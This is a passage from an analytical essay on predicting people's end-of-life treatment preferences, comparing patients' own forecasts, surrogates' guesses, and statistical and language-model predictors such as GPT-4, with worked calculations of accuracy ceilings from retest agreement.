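Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues, in *Are They Really That Happy?*, tested the objection that patients merely use higher numbers. They asked 265 people with lung disease, 366 with diabetes and 456 with neither to rate the quality of life in 25 situations, including both diseases, dandruff, a bad marriage and paralysis. If the objection were right, patients would rate everything higher but put the situations in the same order as healthy people. Instead, patients ranked their own disease higher than healthy people did, and their ratings across the whole list gave no sign that they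 used the scale differently. This is good evidence that patients see their own disease differently, but a ranking can't show how much better they feel.

Other evidence suggests that recalibration does happen. *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* (Edelaar-Peeters and Stiggelbout, 2013) followed 44 Dutch patients with spinal cord injuries from early rehabilitation until after they had gone home. The patients rated their health by marking a line between death and perfect health. They also made a time trade-off, choosing how many years of life they would give up to have perfect health. Someone who expects to live 20 years and would give up five has a score of 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. A year means the same before and after an injury, so this measure should be harder to recalibrate.

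Shortly before discharge, the patients predicted that they would score 0.75 on the line at home, but they scored 0.65. On the time trade-off, they predicted 0.68 and scored 0.69. Once home, they also rated their earlier health lower on the line than they had at the time, as expected if their standards had risen. Edelaar-Peeters and Stiggelbout conclude that patients can anticipate adaptation and that recalibration distorts scores on the line.

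Individual errors were large, and they were wider on the time trade-off than on the line. Overestimates and underestimates cancelled out, so a group's average forecast could be almost perfect even when many of its members were badly wrong. These patients had also been living with their injuries for months, so we can't infer from their accuracy how well a healthy person would have done.

Lowering one's standards may also be part of feeling better. *Response shifting*, a synthesis of interview studies, describes patients who lowered their expectations to avoid disappointment or compared themselves with people in worse health. A man who no longer expects to run may be less disappointed that he can't, and it would be odd to call his improved mood a measurement error. Recalibration probably explains some of the gap between healthy people's forecasts and patients' reports, but it is unlikely to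 explain all of it, given the rankings and the size of the gap for dialysis.

### Foreseeing the choice

Someone who overestimates how miserable an illness would make her may refuse treatment that she would later want. Riis and colleagues give the example of a patient who is too reluctant to have bowel surgery because she dreads life with a stoma bag. They also point out that people care about meaning, achievement and identity, as well as mood. Correcting a person's forecast of her mood may therefore not change her choice.

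A direct test would be to ask people what they would choose if they had a particular illness, then ask again once some of them had it. The nearest evidence comes from studies that track preferences as patients' health changes. Auriemma and colleagues' review included nine such studies, which found no consistent relationship between changes in health and changes in preference. If adaptation always made people want more treatment than they had expected, patients should have wanted more treatment as their health declined.

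*End-of-Life Care Preferences of Older Patients with Multimorbidity* reports a pattern that fits the adaptation account better. Most older patients with several illnesses would accept treatments such as resuscitation or a ventilator in their current state, but fewer would accept them if they became terminally ill or dependent. We would have to ask them again in the worse state to learn whether they were right that they would refuse treatment or had changed their minds.

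People can also misjudge whether their preferences will change. Etkind and colleagues gave the frail patients in London questionnaires and also interviewed 17 of them. Some expected their preferences to stay the same but later changed them, while others expected changes that didn't happen. The interviews suggested that preferences were less likely to change when they matched a person's underlying values, such as a wish to remain independent, and more likely to when they depended on a particular situation.

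### What a changed answer can mean

Suppose the mother in the earlier example said last year that she would refuse a ventilator, and now says she would accept one. She may not have changed her mind. People answer difficult questions somewhat inconsistently, especially when the options seem about equally good. If every patient had a fixed preference but gave the opposite answer one time in ten, two answers would match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), almost exactly the agreement in the cancer study after a month. Under the same assumption, about 72% of those patients would have given the same answer throughout, and 68% actually did. Random variation could therefore explain nearly all the change in that study, although real monthly changes of mind would fit the results about as well. One patient chose comfort, then longer life, then comfort, then longer life again. Such variation also limits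 how accurately anyone could predict her next answer.

Counting changes in only one direction can be misleading when people answer inconsistently. *Elderly people's decisions about end-of-life medical treatment may change over time* summarises a study by Lockhart, Ditto and colleagues of how older people judged severe conditions such as coma. For four of these conditions, a quarter to a third of those who first called the condition worse than death later called it better than death. Some people would switch this way through inconsistency alone, and the count leaves out anyone who switched the other way. But people were less consistent when more time had passed between interviews, which suggests that some of them had really changed their minds.

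The mother's values may instead be the same as before, and she may have learned something, such as that she would probably need the ventilator for only three days. Wrong information can also change an answer. Murali and colleagues describe a study in which patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to shift towards aggressive care. A doctor who notices such a change should check what the patient believes about her illness before trusting the new answer over the old one.

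A passing mood could produce the same reversal. In the studies Murali and colleagues reviewed, depression was associated with changes in patients' goals, and hopelessness with a shift from extending life towards improving its quality. If the mother answers while frightened after a bad night, she may answer differently the following week. But low mood can last for months, and a person who feels hopeless may have understood her prognosis correctly, so her mood alone doesn't show that her answer is mistaken.

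Finally, the mother's values may have changed permanently. Lacey and colleagues describe a disabled woman who comes to care less about physical activity and more about her spiritual life. A similar change in the mother should affect more than her answer about ventilators. She might also give new answers about feeding tubes and nursing homes, and keep giving them after her mood and circumstances had changed. Doctors would then know that she had two different wishes, and would have to decide whether the earlier or later one should govern.

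Two answers alone can't show why a person's preference changed. Asking again soon after the second answer helps to identify random variation, and asking again after a fright has passed helps to identify a mood. To find out whether the person learned something or came to value something else, researchers would have to ask why the answer changed. They have done this less often than they have counted changes. *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* (Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues, 2025) analysed 39 studies of older people, of which 26 were observational and collected only quantitative data at intervals.

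## Whether other people are harder to predict than oneself

If people often misjudge what they would want in an illness, a relative with a more detached view might predict it better. One argument against this is that people predict others by first predicting themselves, so predicting another person is no easier.

Latham's *Nobody Knows What You'll Want* discusses surrogates' errors alongside a study in which patients who became less able to manage daily activities grew more willing to accept treatments that would leave them disabled. Auriemma and colleagues found no consistent pattern of this kind across studies, and Latham's evidence doesn't show whether the patient or the surrogate makes larger errors.

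### Starting from oneself

*Changing Places* (Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013) divides the prediction into two steps. The son of the woman with the stroke first imagines what he would want if he could not breathe, then adjusts for how he thinks his mother differs from him. If he underestimates how much breathlessness would change his own wishes, he will tend to underestimate it for her too, even if he knows exactly how they differ.

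Suppose, with invented numbers, that he would be 60% likely to accept the ventilator but expects to be only 30% likely. He correctly believes that his mother is 10 points less willing than he is, so he predicts 20% for her when the true figure is 50%. He is then off by 30 points about both himself and her. But if he wrongly thought she was 10 points more willing, he would predict 40% and be off by only 10 points about her. Because a mistaken adjustment can cancel part of the first error, the argument makes it likely, but not certain, that predicting others is no easier than predicting oneself.

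People report imagining themselves in the other person's place. Van Boven and Loewenstein (2003) asked students to imagine the thoughts and feelings of three hikers stranded without food, and 79% mentioned changing places with the hikers. Van Boven and colleagues describe a later study in which men said they did this even for a woman whose son had nearly died at birth, and women said they did it for a man with testicular cancer. About half the students named a similar experience of their own, such as a bad flu or a boyfriend who cheated.

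Even having been through much the same experience may not make people more accurate. Hodges and colleagues (2010) found that new mothers felt they understood other new mothers better than pregnant women felt they did, but the new mothers were no better at working out what those mothers were thinking.

### Mugs and chocolate bars

Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein (2000), in *Egocentric Empathy Gaps Between Owners and Buyers*, tested the argument with the endowment effect, the tendency to value an object more once one owns it. They gave coffee mugs to about half of 61 Cornell students, chosen at random, and treated the rest as buyers. On average, owners would sell for $5.40 and buyers would pay $1.56. Buyers guessed that the average owner would sell for $4.06, and owners guessed that the average buyer would pay $2.93. Each group therefore expected only about two-thirds of the actual difference.

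Students who had learned about the endowment effect in class did no better, nor did students in a second experiment who were offered $2 for an accurate guess. In a third experiment, students acted as agents who had $10 to buy a mug and could keep the change. They offered too little, and owners accepted only 19% of the offers. In a separate study, agents who got feedback learned over five rounds what mug owners wanted, but went back to their initial offers when the object changed.

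To test whether errors about oneself cause errors about others, Van Boven and colleagues gave some agents a mug of their own.

| Average for each group | Agents without a mug | Agents with a mug |
|---|---|---|
| Price at which they would sell if they were owners | $5.06 | $5.91 |
| Prediction of the owner's lowest price | $4.90 | $5.35 |
| Offer for the owner's mug | $5.36 | $6.24 |

Earlier owners had wanted about $7 for their mugs, so agents without a mug guessed roughly $2 too low, both for themselves and for others. Having a mug reliably raised the price agents imagined wanting themselves and the offers they made. But it did not reliably raise their predictions of the owner's price, the most direct measure of how well they could predict another person. With only 54 students, the experiment could have missed an effect on these predictions.

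A later experiment in *Changing Places* compares the errors more fully. Its 76 students were either owners or potential buyers of a chocolate bar or a highlighter. They predicted the price that people in the other role would state, and the price they would state themselves in that role. Because the researchers assigned the roles at random, we can compare the average of each prediction with the prices that people in that role actually stated.

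| Who predicted | Real average price in the other role | Error about themselves | Error about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers of chocolate | $2.52 | $1.40 too low | $1.41 too low |
| Buyers of a highlighter | $1.66 | $0.52 too low | $0.56 too low |
| Owners of chocolate | $1.06 | $0.64 too high | $1.17 too high |
| Owners of a highlighter | $0.97 | $0.24 too high | $0.54 too high |

Buyers were almost exactly as wrong about themselves as about others, as we would expect from the argument. Owners were about twice as wrong about others as about themselves. One possible reason is that people generally overestimate what others will pay for goods, as Frederick (2012) found in *Overestimating others' willingness to pay*. This would add to owners' errors about buyers, but it can't explain why buyers underestimated the price owners would demand. The groups were also small, so the difference between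 owners and buyers may not be reliable.

### Thirst after exercise

Bodily states have a similar effect. Van Boven and Loewenstein (2003) surveyed people at a campus gym just before or just after at least 20 minutes of vigorous exercise. The survey described three hikers lost without food or water and asked whether thirst or hunger would be worse for the hikers, and which would be worse for the respondents themselves in that situation. Before exercise, 57% chose thirst for the hikers and 61% chose it for themselves. After exercise, when people were thirstier, the figures were 88% and 92%.

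Thirst therefore shifted both predictions by 31 points. In a statistical analysis, people's thirst was related to their predictions about the hikers only through their predictions about themselves. This fits the two-step account, but the same people answered both questions in one short survey and may have kept their answers consistent. The difference between the groups shows that at least one group was wrong on average, but because the hikers were imaginary, we can't tell which.

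Later studies found conditions that strengthen or weaken the effect. Ahn, Oettingen and Gollwitzer (2017), in *Projection of visceral needs*, found that people projected thirst more when the researchers made them very thirsty and did not let them drink. O'Brien and Ellsworth (2012) surveyed people outdoors in a Michigan winter or inside a warm building. Those in the cold were more likely to predict that a lost hiker would suffer from cold, but not if the hiker had opposing political views. People may rely less on their own state when the other person seems different, as in the gambling experiments by Stuchlý and colleagues.

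### Forecasts compared with behaviour

A fairer comparison of how well people predict themselves and others requires checking both predictions against actual behavior. In a 2005 experiment that Van Boven and colleagues describe, some participants were offered $5 to dance to Rick James's "Super Freak" in front of an audience, and 8% agreed. Of the participants who only imagined the offer, 31% thought they would accept it and 36% thought another participant would.

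People predicted others' behavior more accurately than their own in experiments on generosity and civic duty. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, found that people overestimated how generously they would behave but were considerably more accurate about others. Dunning (2013), in *The paradox of knowing*, gives the figures for these experiments and for a later one on whether people would help a researcher who had spilled a jigsaw puzzle.

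| Behaviour | Forecast for oneself | Forecast for others | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Voting in a presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Cooperating in a laboratory game | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Helping with the puzzle, alone | about 90% | 72% | 50% |
| Helping with the puzzle, in a group of three | about 90% | 50% | 23% |
| Dancing for $5 | 31% | 36% | 8% |

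People were too optimistic about themselves in every row. They expected others to behave less well on charity, voting and helping, which made their forecasts of others more accurate. But they also expected others to be less embarrassed about dancing, which made those forecasts less accurate. Even when people faced the real offer to dance, 31% predicted that another participant would accept.

The puzzle experiment is the hardest to reconcile with the two-step account. Participants thought that being in a group would make no difference to their own behaviour, but they predicted a 22-point drop in helping by others. The real drop was 27 points. If they had started from their forecasts for themselves and made the same adjustment in both situations, they would have predicted no drop for others either. They seem to have applied what they knew about people in general to others but not to themselves.

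In their last two studies, Epley and Dunning found that people readily used the population's base rate (how common a behaviour was) to predict others but were unwilling to use it to predict themselves. Macmillan Learning describes a survey in which 137 people applying for marriage licences correctly estimated that half of marriages end in divorce, but most put their own chance of divorce at zero.

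These outsiders therefore had a realistic idea of how people usually behave, and no flattering self-image to protect. But predicting how many people will do something is easier than predicting which people will. In one voting study, peers who knew five facts about a person's attitude to the election were about as accurate as that person in predicting whether he or she would vote (correlations of 0.48 and 0.51).

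Knowing oneself still helped surprisingly little. If 83% of students said they would buy a daffodil and 43% did, at least 40% must have been wrong about themselves, so at most 60% were right. Someone who predicted that nobody would buy one would have been right 57% of the time.

The bias is not universal. Dunning reports a study of children at a summer school on Mallorca who predicted how many sweets they would give away. Children from more individualist countries, such as Britain, gave far fewer than they had predicted, while those from more collectivist countries, such as Spain, gave as many as they had predicted. The bias may also affect treatment choices less, because they have no obviously virtuous answer, although a patient who wants to seem brave or undemanding might misjudge herself in a similar way.

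### Roommates and relationships

Outsiders who know a person well sometimes predict that person's relationships more accurately than the person does. MacDonald and Ross (1999), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Predictions about Dating Relationships*, asked students, their roommates and their parents how long the students' relationships would last. According to the American Psychological Association's *Psychologists Explore Why Relationships Last* (1997), the studies involved 74 students, and the researchers checked after six months and again a year later which couples were still together. Roommates predicted best, followed by parents, and the students were the least accurate despite being the most confident.

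The students' ratings of their relationships' quality predicted more accurately than their parents' or roommates' ratings whether the relationships would last a year, so the students did not lack information. A student who privately rated her relationship as mediocre still predicted that it would last, because she concentrated on its strengths. Her roommate knew less about the relationship but gave more weight to its problems.

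*Intra- and extra-dyadic perceptions of romantic relationships* found the same optimism in a larger group of 325 students, who saw their relationships more positively than 340 of their friends did. But whether a relationship lasts also depends on the partner, so these studies don't directly measure how well people predict their own preferences.

If patients resemble these students, a daughter could learn more from asking her father how he has coped with past illnesses than from asking what he thinks he would choose. Dunning adds that people know more than observers do about their own private doubts and anxieties. For example, a daughter may not know that her father dreads being alone in hospital.

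### Borrowing a stranger's experience

People can also ask an outsider who has already had the experience. Gilbert and colleagues (2009) tested this in two experiments, described in National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*. In one, involving 33 female students, women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some saw the man's profile and photograph, while others learned only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. The average error was half as large with the other woman's report as with the profile and photograph.

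In the second experiment, 88 students predicted how they would feel if someone judged them to have an unflattering type of personality. The average error was 63% smaller among those who read only how another student had reacted than among those who read descriptions of the personality types. Yet after the speed dates, 75% of the women believed that the profile would have given them the better forecast.

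The stranger had already been through the event, which the forecaster could only imagine. But the forecaster was still predicting her own enjoyment of the date, with the stranger's report as evidence, and the stranger made no prediction about her. The experiment therefore shows that people can predict their own reactions better with the right information.

This method depends on people reacting alike. Gilbert thinks they usually do, but Harvard Magazine notes that it works poorly where reactions vary widely. It might help a healthy person imagine life on dialysis, since the patients whom Riis and colleagues studied were in a much better mood than healthy people expected to be in their place. It would help less in deciding whether to accept dialysis, because two people could expect the same daily life and disagree about whether it was worth having.

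### How reliable is the answer being predicted?

Even the best possible predictor will sometimes be wrong if the person's own answers vary. In 2014, the bioethicist Scott Kim used this point against patient preference predictors, statistical or machine-learning models that predict a patient's treatment choice from data about that patient or similar ones. He argued that people's preferences about future treatment are only 60–80% reliable, so nobody could validate a predictor beyond that limit, which is no better than surrogates' average accuracy. He also questioned whether everyone has such preferences or wants them to determine their treatment.

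Kim is right that unreliable answers limit accuracy. This limit, the accuracy ceiling, is the highest accuracy any predictor could reach, given how much the person's own answers vary. It is not the same number as the reliability, but we can work out its range from retest agreement.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a woman's answer varies at random around a stable tendency. Let q be the chance that she gives her more usual answer on any one occasion. The best anyone can do is to predict that answer, which will be right with probability q. If she answers twice, she can give her usual answer both times or her less usual answer both times, so the probability that the two answers match is

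s = q² + (1 − q)²

Solving this for q gives

q = (1 + √(2s − 1)) ÷ 2

If s is 68%, the square root is 0.6 and q is 80%. So if everyone is equally consistent, retest agreement of 68% allows accuracy of up to 80%.

People may instead differ in how consistent they are. Suppose 36% of them always give the same answer and the other 64% answer as if tossing a coin. Retest agreement is again 68% (0.36 + 0.32). A perfect predictor would be right about everyone in the consistent group and half of the others, so its accuracy would also be 68%.

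These cases are the two extremes. The ceiling can't be lower than s, because q is never less than q² + (1 − q)² when q is at least half. It also can't be higher than the formula's result. The square-root curve bends downwards, so a population whose members differ in consistency has a lower average q than one with the same retest agreement in which everyone is equally consistent.

| Retest agreement | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
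|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 72% |
| 68% | 68% | 80% |
| 80% | 80% | 89% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

If Kim means retest agreement by reliability, his range of 60–80% is therefore compatible with ceilings from 60% to 89%. Researchers could also validate a predictor against several answers from each person. If everyone gives their usual answer 80% of the time, a perfect predictor would match the majority of three answers about 90% of the time. Using several answers would not help with people who answer at random, since they have no usual answer.

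The formula also affects the comparison between self and other. A person's earlier answer correctly predicts her next one at the rate of retest agreement, s. If s is 68%, her husband could in principle be right up to 80% of the time, because he may know which way she usually leans, whereas her earlier answer might have been one of the unusual ones. Her own statement would then be a weaker guide than his prediction, even though he knows nothing about her that she doesn't know herself.

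### Are surrogates already at the ceiling?

If Kim is right, surrogates may already predict about as well as anyone could. The 68% accuracy in the 2006 review by Shalowitz and colleagues falls within his range, but the review covered different people and questions from the retest studies.

In Jabbarian and colleagues' study of cancer patients, patients' answers a month apart agreed 81% of the time, which puts the ceiling on predictive accuracy between 81% and 89%. If the same ceiling applied to the choices that surrogates predict, surrogates' accuracy would be 13 to 21 points below it. If retest agreement on those choices were 68%, the gap would be 0 to 12 points. Choosing between these estimates requires measuring surrogates' accuracy and retest agreement in the same people, with the same questions.

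Even when the ceiling on accuracy is high, knowing the person may add little. Suppose every patient refuses a treatment 80% of the time, at random, and otherwise accepts it. Retest agreement is 68% and the ceiling is 80%. Because the patients don't differ, guessing that everyone will refuse already reaches that ceiling, and no surrogate or model could do better by learning about the individual.

"Random" here also means random as far as the predictor can tell. If a patient's answer depends on how she slept, a nurse who has just seen her might predict today's answer better than someone who knows only her usual view.

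### When the preference itself changes

The formula assumes that a person's tendency stays the same. A real change of mind limits how well earlier evidence can predict the person's preferences, but it doesn't necessarily limit how well current evidence can.

Suppose everyone has a completely reliable preference, but one person in five reverses theirs during the year, and nobody can foresee who. Retest agreement after a year would be 80%. A researcher who mistook the changes for random variation might conclude that predictions could be up to 89% accurate. In fact, predictions from last year's evidence could be at most 80% accurate, while someone who learned each person's current preference could be right every time.

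The loss is smaller when answers also vary randomly. If people give their usual answer 80% of the time and one in ten has since switched to the opposite usual answer, the best accuracy possible from earlier evidence falls from 80% to 74% (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). The same limit applies to an old advance directive, a surrogate relying on an old conversation, and a model trained on the person's past choices. A surrogate who has talked to the patient since she changed her mind could do better.

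Foreseeable changes in preference matter less, because a predictor can allow for them. If most people who refuse life with a stoma bag in advance come to accept it within six months of surgery, an outsider who knows this could be more accurate than a patient who still imagines that she would never adapt. The outsider would need evidence from people who had been through the change.

### A study that would settle the comparison

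Researchers would need to check a patient's own forecast and an outsider's forecast against the choice the patient later makes. The dancing experiment came close, but it compared group averages and concerned a trivial decision.

People with failing kidneys would be suitable participants, since many will start dialysis and remain able to speak for themselves. Before starting, each patient would predict whether, after six months on dialysis, she would want to continue it and whether she would want resuscitation or a ventilator. Her chosen surrogate would make the same predictions separately. A random half of the surrogates would hear the patient's predictions first, to test whether they could improve on them.

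After six months on dialysis, the patient would say what she now wanted. The researchers would also need to ask her twice within a few days at each stage, before dialysis and after six months, to separate random variation from real change. The surrogate would predict again at six months, to show how much recent contact adds to accuracy.

Comparing the patients' and surrogates' forecasts with a guess based on the majority of an earlier group of dialysis patients would show whether patients or surrogates knew something that a survey of other patients could not provide.

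The study would need roughly 1,000 patients with answers at six months to have a good chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points in accuracy between patients' and surrogates' forecasts on a single question. This assumes that exactly one of the two forecasts is right in about a third of cases. Detecting a ten-point difference would require about 260 patients. Some patients would die or stop dialysis before six months. Researchers would also have to follow those who stopped, because they might be the ones who had predicted most accurately that they couldn't bear it.

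## How well statistical and language models predict individuals

If a survey of earlier patients records their age, health and opinions along with their preferences, researchers can check what people like a particular patient tended to want, as well as what the majority wanted. Patient preference predictors automate this comparison. Some use only demographic facts, such as age and sex, while others add health records and answers to questions about values. A newer kind gives a language model the person's own words or past choices.

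The idea of a patient preference predictor goes back to 2007, and Annette Rid and David Wendler set out a formal proposal in 2014, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*. In *Patient preference predictors revisited*, Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025) found no predictor in real clinical use after 18 years, so the evidence comes from surveys and small experiments.

### Predicting from demographic averages

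Rid and Wendler proposed surveying large numbers of people about their background, health, values and experiences, and about what they would want in imagined medical situations. A statistical model then estimates how each characteristic relates to wanting a treatment. When a doctor enters a new patient's characteristics, the model gives a probability, such as a 70% chance that the patient would want resuscitation. To measure accuracy, researchers usually treat a probability above 50% as a prediction of "yes".

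*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp et al.) gives the example of a young woman in a coma. If most young women of a similar background would refuse continued tube feeding in her condition, the model predicts that she would refuse it too. The prediction is useful only if she resembles these women in the ways that matter and the survey behind it asked about a situation like hers.

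Knowing a person's demographic group may not improve predictions of what they want, even when the groups differ. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 65% of people want a treatment and we know only whether each person is in the younger or older half of the population.

| Younger half who want it | Older half who want it | Majority guess | Demographic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 55% | 65% | 65% |
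| 85% | 45% | 65% | 70% |

In the first row, most people in both halves want the treatment, so the model predicts "yes" for everyone, as the majority guess does. In the second row, it predicts refusal for the older half and is correct for 55% of them. Knowing someone's age improves accuracy only if it changes the prediction for some people. The probabilities may still help a doctor, who has more reason to look for other evidence when a patient has a 55% chance of wanting treatment than when the chance is 75%.

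### Adding health records and values

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke et al., 2025) presents the first proof of concept of a preference predictor trained with machine learning. The models predicted whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped, using data on 1,811 Swiss participants in the ageing survey that Meier and colleagues used to study couples.

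The researchers trained three models. The first used demographic data, the second used information that a hospital would probably have in its electronic records, and the third added richer information about individual preferences. According to *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, a Code & Cure podcast in which an AI researcher and an emergency doctor discuss the study, the second model's data included medical conditions and smoking, and the third's included how much people minded being a burden, how often they prayed and how lonely they were.

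Starke and colleagues used fivefold cross-validation so that they tested each model only on people it had not been trained on. They divided the participants into five groups, trained the model on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every group. The most accurate of the three models was right 70.6% of the time, and all three were more accurate than the participants' partners.

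According to Code & Cure, about 800 participants had a partner in the study, and these partners were correct about 58% of the time. This figure probably counts "no idea" as a wrong answer. Meier and colleagues found that 27.3% of partners in their sample answered wrongly about resuscitation. If 58% were right, about 15% must have had no idea, and the partners who made a prediction were right about 68% of the time (58 ÷ 85.3).

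Guessing that everyone wanted resuscitation would have been right for roughly 63% to 65% of people. In the sample of couples, 63.3% wanted it, and Meier, Vilpert and colleagues reported 65.2% among Swiss adults aged 58 or over. Both samples differ from Starke and colleagues', but all three come from the same wave of the survey.

| Predictor | Accuracy for resuscitation |
|---|---|
| Partners, counting "no idea" as wrong | about 58% |
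| Partners who made a prediction | about 68% |
| Majority guess | 63–65% |
| Demographic model | above 60% |
| Most accurate model | 70.6% |

If we leave out the partners who had no idea, the best model's lead over partners falls from nearly 13 points to about three. Much of its advantage may therefore come from always giving an answer. That is still useful to a doctor when a patient's partner has no idea, but the doctor could also use the majority guess.

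The best model beat the majority guess by five to seven points. The demographic model may not have beaten it at all, since the podcast gives its accuracy only as "above 60%". That would be unsurprising if most people in nearly every demographic group want resuscitation, as in the first row of the invented example.

To judge how much room for improvement remained, we also need the accuracy ceiling. If people gave the same answer about resuscitation 80% of the time when asked again, similar to the cancer patients in the earlier retest study, the ceiling would be between 80% and 89%. We can then calculate how much of the possible improvement a model achieved:

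share of possible improvement = (accuracy − majority guess) ÷ (ceiling − majority guess)

Guessing the majority answer was right 65.2% of the time, and the best model achieved between 23% and 36% of the possible improvement over that baseline. This estimate depends on a retest figure from different people answering a different question, but it suggests that the model missed most of what someone could have known about these individuals.

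Surrogates in the 2001 trial of advance directives gained nothing from reading about a patient's values, perhaps because they had to work out for themselves what those values implied about treatment. The personalised model could instead learn from about 1,450 other people how answers about values relate to answers about resuscitation. Code & Cure still reports that demographic facts were the strongest predictors. This is compatible with the personalised model being the most accurate, because age could be the most useful single fact while many answers about values each add a little.

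A hospital would rarely have those answers for an unconscious patient. If she had once filled in a questionnaire about loneliness, prayer and being a burden, it could also have included a question about resuscitation. Her answers about values would be most useful for predicting decisions the questionnaire hadn't covered, but Starke and colleagues tested only a single decision, so they didn't measure this.

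The model also learns any misunderstandings behind people's answers, such as the Swiss respondents' overestimates of how often people survive resuscitation. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues note that the question did not mention alternatives such as comfort care, so some people may have chosen resuscitation because they thought they would otherwise be abandoned. A model could predict these answers perfectly and still be wrong about what well-informed patients would choose.

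The survey answers were also about an imagined event. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* points out that a model may predict what someone now says about a future illness but not what they will want once they have it. A relative's prediction has the same limitation.

### Giving a language model someone's past choices

A language model can use personal information in two main ways. The simpler is to put a person's past choices or writing into the prompt, followed by a new question, which leaves the model unchanged. The other is fine-tuning, in which developers train the model further on the person's text, changing its parameters. Earp and colleagues propose a personalised predictor of this second kind. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* describes it as a language model fine-tuned on a patient's digital footprint, such as social media posts.

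Both methods start with a model that has learned a lot about what people generally want. If it correctly predicts that a patient would accept antibiotics, it may have used only that general knowledge and nothing from her posts. Researchers can test this by comparing its predictions with and without the personal information.

Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, tested GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, on 50 synthetic patients. The researchers generated the patients' choices from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each patient answered 48 questions, each a choice between two treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost. GPT-4 predicted 20 of each patient's answers from the other 28.

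GPT-4 was right about 70% of the time. In another experiment, its accuracy rose from 53% when it saw five answers to 64% when it saw ten, and then levelled off. It was also more accurate when the two treatments differed more obviously, but anyone would find people's choices easier to predict in such cases.

Cheng and colleagues compare this accuracy with that of human surrogates, but no surrogate answered these questions. The comparison therefore has the same problem as comparing the doctors in Akron with relatives in other studies. In a later study, the researchers describe earlier work of this kind as predicting average choices from data in which preferences varied little. If the synthetic patients mostly wanted similar things, GPT-4 could do well by learning what the group wanted, even if it couldn't recognise a patient whose wishes were unusual.

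That later study, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), simulated 605 patients with more varied preferences. Each made six choices between two donor kidneys, which differed in how long the patient would wait, how long the kidney would work normally and how long it would work poorly. GPT-4 saw one, three or five of a patient's choices and predicted another.

| Past choices shown | GPT-4's accuracy | Its average confidence (0–100) |
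|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.5% | 75.6 |
| 3 | 78.2% | about 79 |
| 5 | 80.0% | about 79 |

Seeing four more choices added 4.5 percentage points, or 27 correct predictions out of 605. GPT-4 probably learned something about individual patients from these choices, but it may have reached much of the initial 75.5% by picking the kidney that most people would prefer. A test in which it saw no past choices would show how much. GPT-4's average confidence was close to its accuracy, but we can't tell from this whether it was right more often about the patients for whom it was more confident.

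Synthetic data do have one advantage, which is that researchers can calculate the ceiling exactly. Cheng and colleagues generated the kidney choices with a mixed logit model, a standard statistical model of choice in which each patient gives different weights to the features of the options. In its basic form, the chance that a patient chooses kidney A over kidney B is

probability of choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d))

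where d is how much more the patient values A than B. If d is 1, the patient chooses A 73% of the time, so even someone who knew all her weights could be right only 73% of the time. If d is 2, the ceiling rises to 88%. GPT-4's 80% could therefore be nearly perfect if the kidneys were closely matched, or mediocre if one was usually much better.

The formula is also simple enough that an ordinary statistical model might learn a patient's weights as well as GPT-4 does. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared several language models with a small neural network at predicting people's moral choices about which patient should receive a kidney. Showing the language models 20 of a respondent's choices produced little or no systematic improvement in how accurately they predicted that person's other choices. The neural network, trained on the same 20 choices, was right 82% of the time when respondents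 had to choose a patient, and 76% when they could also express indecision.

The choices therefore contained information about the individual the language models did not use. Language models can sometimes learn from examples, since GPT-4 improved slightly with the synthetic kidney patients. But if someone has answered many similar questions in a fixed format, a small model fitted to her answers may predict the next one better than a language model given the same answers. Language models have a clearer potential advantage with letters and conversations, which a simple statistical model can't readily use.

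### Small tests with real people

Studies of simulated patients can't test whether a model predicts better than someone who knows the patient, because simulated patients have no relatives. In a 2026 preprint, Thiha and colleagues made this comparison for a method called dilemma training, with only 12 people, each paired with a surrogate. The model was right 81.7% of the time, surrogates alone 55.0%, and surrogates assisted by the model 61.7%.

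These percentages would fit 60 answers, or five per pair, with 49 correct for the model, 33 for the surrogates and 37 for the assisted surrogates. If so, the model's assistance accounted for only four more correct answers, which could easily be chance. The model's lead over unassisted surrogates is much larger, but it comes from only 12 people. Answers from the same person tend to be related, so 60 answers from 12 people provide less evidence than 60 answers from 60 people would.

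If the pattern held in a larger study, it would suggest surrogates often disregard a model's predictions even when they are correct. These surrogates would have been much more accurate if they had adopted all of the model's predictions. A surrogate in a real case might have good reason to reject a prediction, but the pattern means a hospital can't assume that families will become as accurate as the model they consult.

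NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports even higher agreement from a project in Singapore. The project's language model presents a person with structured scenarios and learns from her responses how she weighs longevity, comfort, independence and the burden on others. It then suggests treatment choices in new situations. An early prototype agreed with participants 86.7% of the time, but NUS Medicine gives no sample size.

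It also matters whether participants chose before or after seeing the system's suggestion. The developers intend the system to help people deliberate by showing them which values support each recommendation, so a participant may be persuaded by its reasons. Agreement could then reflect a change in the person's view as well as an accurate prediction, as with the couples who discussed treatment in front of a nurse. To test prediction alone, researchers would have to record the person's choice before showing the suggestion.

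### Demographics or earlier opinions?

*What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025) compared how useful demographics and past opinions are for predicting a person's beliefs, using data on 5,775 people who had voted in debates on Debate.org. The topics ranged from euthanasia and the existence of God to whether bishops are more valuable than knights in chess.

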